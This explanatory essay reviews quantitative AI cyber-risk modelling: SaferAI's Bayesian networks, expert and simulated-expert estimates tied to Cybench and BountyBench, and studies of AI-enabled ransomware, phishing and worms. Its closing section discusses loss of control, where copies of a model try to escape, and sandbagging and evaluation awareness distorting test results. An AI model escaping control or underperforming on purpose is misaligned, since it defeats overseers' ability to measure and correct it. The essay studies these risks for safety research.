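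Murray and colleagues also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice incorrect probabilities. They falsified three of the twelve they sent him, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, and the probabilities were for attacks without AI, where historical data can expose a mistake.

### Knowledge and autonomy in a three-step attack

SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from each quantity to the ones it affects. The probabilities for each quantity depend on those that affect it.

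Suppose criminals want to extort money from a company. They have to plan the attack, break into the network and collect a ransom. Planning takes specialist knowledge of the company's equipment, so a knowledge score informs that step. An agentic score informs the break-in, and neither score affects the ransom. The numbers here are invented:

| Step | Evidence | Chance if the score is low | Chance if the score is high |
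|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the attack | Knowledge score | 30% | 60% |
| Break in | Agentic score | 10% | 40% |
| Collect the ransom | None | 50% | 50% |

Each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so multiplying all three gives the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If criminals make 200 attempts a year and each success does $1 million of damage, the expected harm is as follows:

| Knowledge score | Agentic score | Chance of success | Expected yearly harm |
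|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 1.5% | $3 million |
| High | Low | 3% | $6 million |
| Low | High | 6% | $12 million |
| High | High | 12% | $24 million |

The network can also show how much each ability contributes to the increase in harm. From the first row to the last, harm doubles three times, once because of knowledge and twice because of autonomy. On a logarithmic scale, knowledge therefore contributes a third of the increase and autonomy two thirds. SaferAI uses the same calculation to find which parts of an attack AI affects most.

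A network is most useful when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose a model has a high knowledge score and a low agentic score, but evaluators think there is a 25% chance that poor elicitation hid a high agentic ability. The chance of a successful break-in is then

> 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 40% = 17.5%

and the expected harm rises from $6 million to $10.5 million. The evaluators now run a second test with a larger token budget, which a model with high ability would pass 80% of the time and one with low ability 10% of the time. If the model passes, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that its ability is high:

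> (0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.1) ≈ 73%

The expected harm rises to about $19 million.

SaferAI's networks don't yet include uncertainty about whether the test results are accurate. Murray and colleagues expect that the risk of poor elicitation or deliberate underperformance would outweigh every other uncertainty if they added it.

### Five experts and a pickle jail

SaferAI first tested the expert estimates on one step of one attack. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) considers a criminal group that has tricked its way into a large company's systems and now needs to create and deploy malware. Forecasters in an earlier study had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%.

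The risk indicator was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles from competitions. It includes the time that the fastest human team took to solve each puzzle, which is a rough measure of difficulty. The experts considered five of the puzzles in a two-hour online workshop, in two separate groups. The table shows each group's average final estimate for the first four:

| Hardest puzzle the model can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
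|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |

Group A thought that a model that could solve hard puzzles would help many criminal groups a lot, because their skills are limited. Group B replied that few criminals know how to use a model well, and that each puzzle isolates one problem, while real malware development involves many connected ones.

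Murray and colleagues estimated that the models of the time raised the attack's overall chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model that could solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. If nothing else in the attack changed, the expected harm with that stronger model would be 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as without AI.

These estimates come from very few people. Nine experts attended, but two left after an hour and the researchers excluded two others who misunderstood the question. By the fourth puzzle, Group A had three members and Group B had two. The workshop is therefore better evidence of why experts disagree than of how much AI helps criminals. More results from Cybench wouldn't have settled the argument, because the groups disagreed about what a solved puzzle implies for a real attack.

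### Nine attacks, mostly with simulated experts

In December 2025, SaferAI extended the method to nine complete attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) divides each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do. The catalogue has 14 categories, such as getting into a network, moving between its machines and stealing data.

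Murray and colleagues considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. In BountyBench, the model has to find, exploit or fix 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The researchers rejected most of the other benchmarks, often for using multiple-choice questions, which they considered unrealistic. A large question set also fits badly with a method that involves asking experts about the hardest task a model can solve.

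The nine models include no knowledge benchmark, so they don't show that the method can combine knowledge and autonomy test results in practice. Biology would be a more natural field to try this in, since evaluators there already use both kinds of test. But SaferAI expects to find fewer experts in both AI and biology than in both AI and cybersecurity.

Experts were hard to recruit even in cybersecurity. SaferAI approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. They made estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against a small company, which required 50 estimates from each person in each of two rounds. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the estimates while playing five invented cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values.

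The table shows how access to the best AI of late 2025 changed expected harm compared with having no AI. Attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable states).

| Attacker | Attack | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Phishing and fake business emails | Rises, by more than in any other scenario |
| Level 2 | Data theft with bought passwords | Rises |
| Level 2 | Stealing network access to sell it | Rises |
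| Level 3 | Flooding a service with traffic | Rises |
| Level 3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises |
| Level 3 | Ransomware against a large company | Falls |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Rises |
| Level 4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Rises |
| Level 5 | Espionage by a leading state | Falls |

The estimated harm would rise significantly further if AI could solve every task in both benchmarks. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. In some scenarios, estimated harm increased mainly because AI attracted more attackers, and in others mainly because it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

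The two falls are doubtful. The simulated experts argued that the AI of the time could slow skilled attackers down or mislead them, which is possible. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, and this lowers the result even when the best guess goes up. For quantities such as damage, SaferAI calculates the mean as

> (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage without AI is estimated at between $1 million and $21 million, with a best guess of $2 million, which gives a mean of $5 million. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to $3 million to account for AI but narrows the range to between $1 million and $5 million, the mean falls to $3 million. SaferAI acknowledges that this effect contributed to the falls.

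### How far apart were the human and simulated experts?

SaferAI could compare human estimates with those of the simulated experts on only one scenario, which involved ransomware. Their estimates of the chance of success at each step differed by 6% on average and by at most 15%. For quantities with no upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the simulated estimates were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

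The method multiplies these quantities, so the gaps compound. If the simulated experts' estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were each 70% lower than the human estimates, their estimate of total harm would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the human one. The actual gap was smaller, but people still estimated much larger increases in total harm than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

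The other eight scenarios may therefore understate the harm considerably. But agreement with nine people wouldn't prove an estimate right. One of the nine gave a figure that was a third of the estimate without AI, and another gave the same answer however hard the benchmark task was. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The rankings of scenarios are somewhat more useful, except where they depend on the narrow ranges.

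### A limit on risk instead of capability

Jackson, Raman and colleagues want developers and governments to use Bayesian networks to set thresholds. Their January 2026 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, criticises developers' current hacking thresholds for relying on words such as "meaningful" and for treating each threshold as a yes-or-no question without probabilities.

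They also object to comparing a new model with earlier AI models. Suppose each release raises expected harm by 20%, and a developer acts only if a model raises it by more than 25% over the previous one. After five releases, expected harm would be about 2.5 times as high, but no model would have crossed the threshold. SaferAI avoids this problem by always comparing with attackers who don't use AI.

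A network can also include evidence from real attacks. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month in 2025. Later that year, Anthropic reported that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group. Such cases are more direct evidence than benchmark scores of what attackers achieve with a model.

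Jackson and colleagues work through phishing as an example but don't propose a specific limit. People still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, and a better estimate of the harm can't settle that.

### What would AI-built worms cost?

GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* starts from a dangerous ability instead of a benchmark score. A worm is malicious software that spreads from computer to computer by itself. The study covers worms that damage data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which both spread worldwide in 2017.

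GovAI concluded that the main obstacle to building one is what it calls an elite exploit. This is attack code that works against widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control from a distance. In a pilot survey, cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters estimated the damage if such an ability became widely available:

| Estimate for 2026 | Change if the ability is widely available |
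|---|---|
| Chance of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more | About three times as high |
| Expected damage from all such worms | Two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars |

The study separately concluded that worms could plausibly do billions of dollars of extra damage a year if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to develop elite exploits.

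GovAI describes the sample as small and all the estimates as highly uncertain. The estimates still justify testing whether models can produce elite exploits, because the possible losses are enormous compared with the cost of a test. But a Cybench score can't be converted into an estimate of worm damage until someone establishes which test results show that a model has this ability. The respondents also disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so they might not agree on a policy even if they agreed on an estimate of harm.

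### Phishing emails and hacking puzzles

The largest increase in SaferAI's results is for phishing, which depends mainly on deceiving people. But neither of SaferAI's benchmarks tests social engineering, and it found no suitable one that does. The simulated experts justified the increase by saying that AI can already write personalised emails and collect information about victims. Their reasoning is plausible, but it has little to do with whether a model can exploit a software flaw.

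The same problem affects steps that are closer to hacking. In the pilot, one expert thought Unbreakable, a puzzle about escaping restrictions in the Python programming language, probably had limited direct use for malware. Others suspected that some puzzles took people a long time because they were tedious rather than hard. When experts doubt that a task is relevant, their estimates mostly reflect their general opinion of AI.

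The method also gives the same estimate for every model that can solve the benchmark's hardest task. SaferAI's "state of the art" was Claude Sonnet 4.5's 55% on Cybench and an OpenAI coding agent's 12.5% on BountyBench. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has completed whole attacks on simulated networks. SaferAI and other researchers would need to add harder tests, such as cyber ranges, and ask the experts again.

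### When good luck comes together

The steps of an attack are not independent, because a skilled attacker is likely to do well at all of them. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of three steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% per step, and multiplying the three averages gives 12.5% for the whole attack. The true rate is 36.5%, nearly all of it due to the skilled half.

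SaferAI reduces this error by asking experts how likely each step is to succeed if the previous step did. In this example, an attacker who completes the first step is probably skilled, so the chance of completing the second is 82%. The calculation works if experts make that adjustment in their heads, which is difficult when an attack uses the same kind of step several times.

Links between the other quantities are a bigger problem. If attacks are easier than expected, more criminals will probably try them, but the simulation draws the two numbers separately. Suppose the chance of success is either 10% or 30%, and there are either 100 or 300 attempts, with each value equally likely. Drawing them separately gives an average of 40 successful attacks. If the high values always occur together, the average is 50.

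Defenders react too, but SaferAI assumes that they don't improve their defences as AI gets better, partly because SaferAI expects attackers to adopt AI faster. It also assumes that attackers can get round a model's safeguards. Both assumptions could make the estimates too high. The estimates also leave out any link between attackers' success and the number of attackers, which makes them too low, and nobody knows whether these errors roughly cancel out.

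### Three quiet years

Very rare attacks leave little data to check an estimate against. Suppose worms that cause $10 billion of damage appear once every ten years on average, and AI triples the rate. The chance of seeing none for three years would fall from 74% to 41%, so three years without one would be only weak evidence that AI had made no difference. By then, few people would still be using the models the estimate was made for.

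Rare disasters can also account for much of the expected harm. SaferAI asks experts for a range around the average damage, not for the chance of an extreme event. Murray and colleagues say this probably makes the total too low, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

Predictions about common attacks are easier to check. One of SaferAI's ransomware models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out substantially more attacks in which it both locks a victim's files and threatens to publish them. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice. SaferAI also wants to publish predictions before researchers run human uplift studies. Comparing either set of predictions with the actual results would be a much better test than comparing one set of experts with another.

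### Why publish numbers that are probably wrong?

Murray and colleagues reply that explicit numbers let critics identify exactly where they disagree and improve the estimate. They compare their work with nuclear power, where methods for estimating risk developed over decades. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first full study of reactor accidents to use probabilities in this way. Critics attacked its estimates, and in early 1979 the commission itself rejected some of the study's findings. But the study had identified seemingly minor failures as a major source of risk, and failures of that kind led to the accident at Three Mile Island that March.

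The comparison is a good argument for building such risk models, but a weaker one for trusting their totals. Engineers can collect years of records on how often a pump or valve fails, whereas attackers change their methods to defeat safety systems, and the AI models they use may be only a few months old.

A simpler alternative is to describe a model to experts and ask how much damage it would do in a year. Their answers could account for new defences and government action, which SaferAI's networks leave out. But if one expert answered $1 billion and another $20 billion, researchers wouldn't know why. Separate estimates for each part of the attack would show whether the experts disagree about the number of criminals, the chance of a break-in or the size of the ransom. Using both methods would be sensible, because a large gap between the direct answer and the calculated total would suggest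 that the network is missing something important.

### When the model is the attacker

SaferAI believes its method can also apply to loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's wishes. It argues that this threat also involves an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. That is true of some scenarios, such as self-replication, where RepliBench scores could inform estimates for several of the steps.

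But Murray and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control has no baseline without AI. Researchers can estimate harm from ransomware by starting with known losses and estimating how much AI adds. This method doesn't work for loss of control because the starting figure is zero, and any multiple of zero is zero. Experts would instead have to estimate the absolute probability of something that has never happened on a large scale.

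The "number of attackers" also means something different when the attackers are copies of one model. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, each with a 0.1% chance of trying to escape. If the copies decided independently, the chance that at least one tried would be about 63%. If they all reacted the same way, the chance would be only 0.1%, but all 1,000 would try at once. Real copies are far from independent because they share the same weights, but their instructions and tasks differ.

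In a misuse scenario, a criminal supplies the motive. To estimate harm from a model acting on its own, researchers would need evidence of whether it would try to cause harm, as well as whether it could. Evaluation awareness could distort the evidence about what it would try, and sandbagging could lower the estimates for every step at once.

A network could still help researchers organise the evidence. It could separate a model's ability to escape from its inclination to do so and from the company's chance of stopping it, much as METR separated means, motive and opportunity. It could also show which uncertainty matters most. But the probabilities would come almost entirely from judgement, and a precise figure for expected harm would overstate how much anyone knows. SaferAI is now taking a more qualitative approach to this threat.
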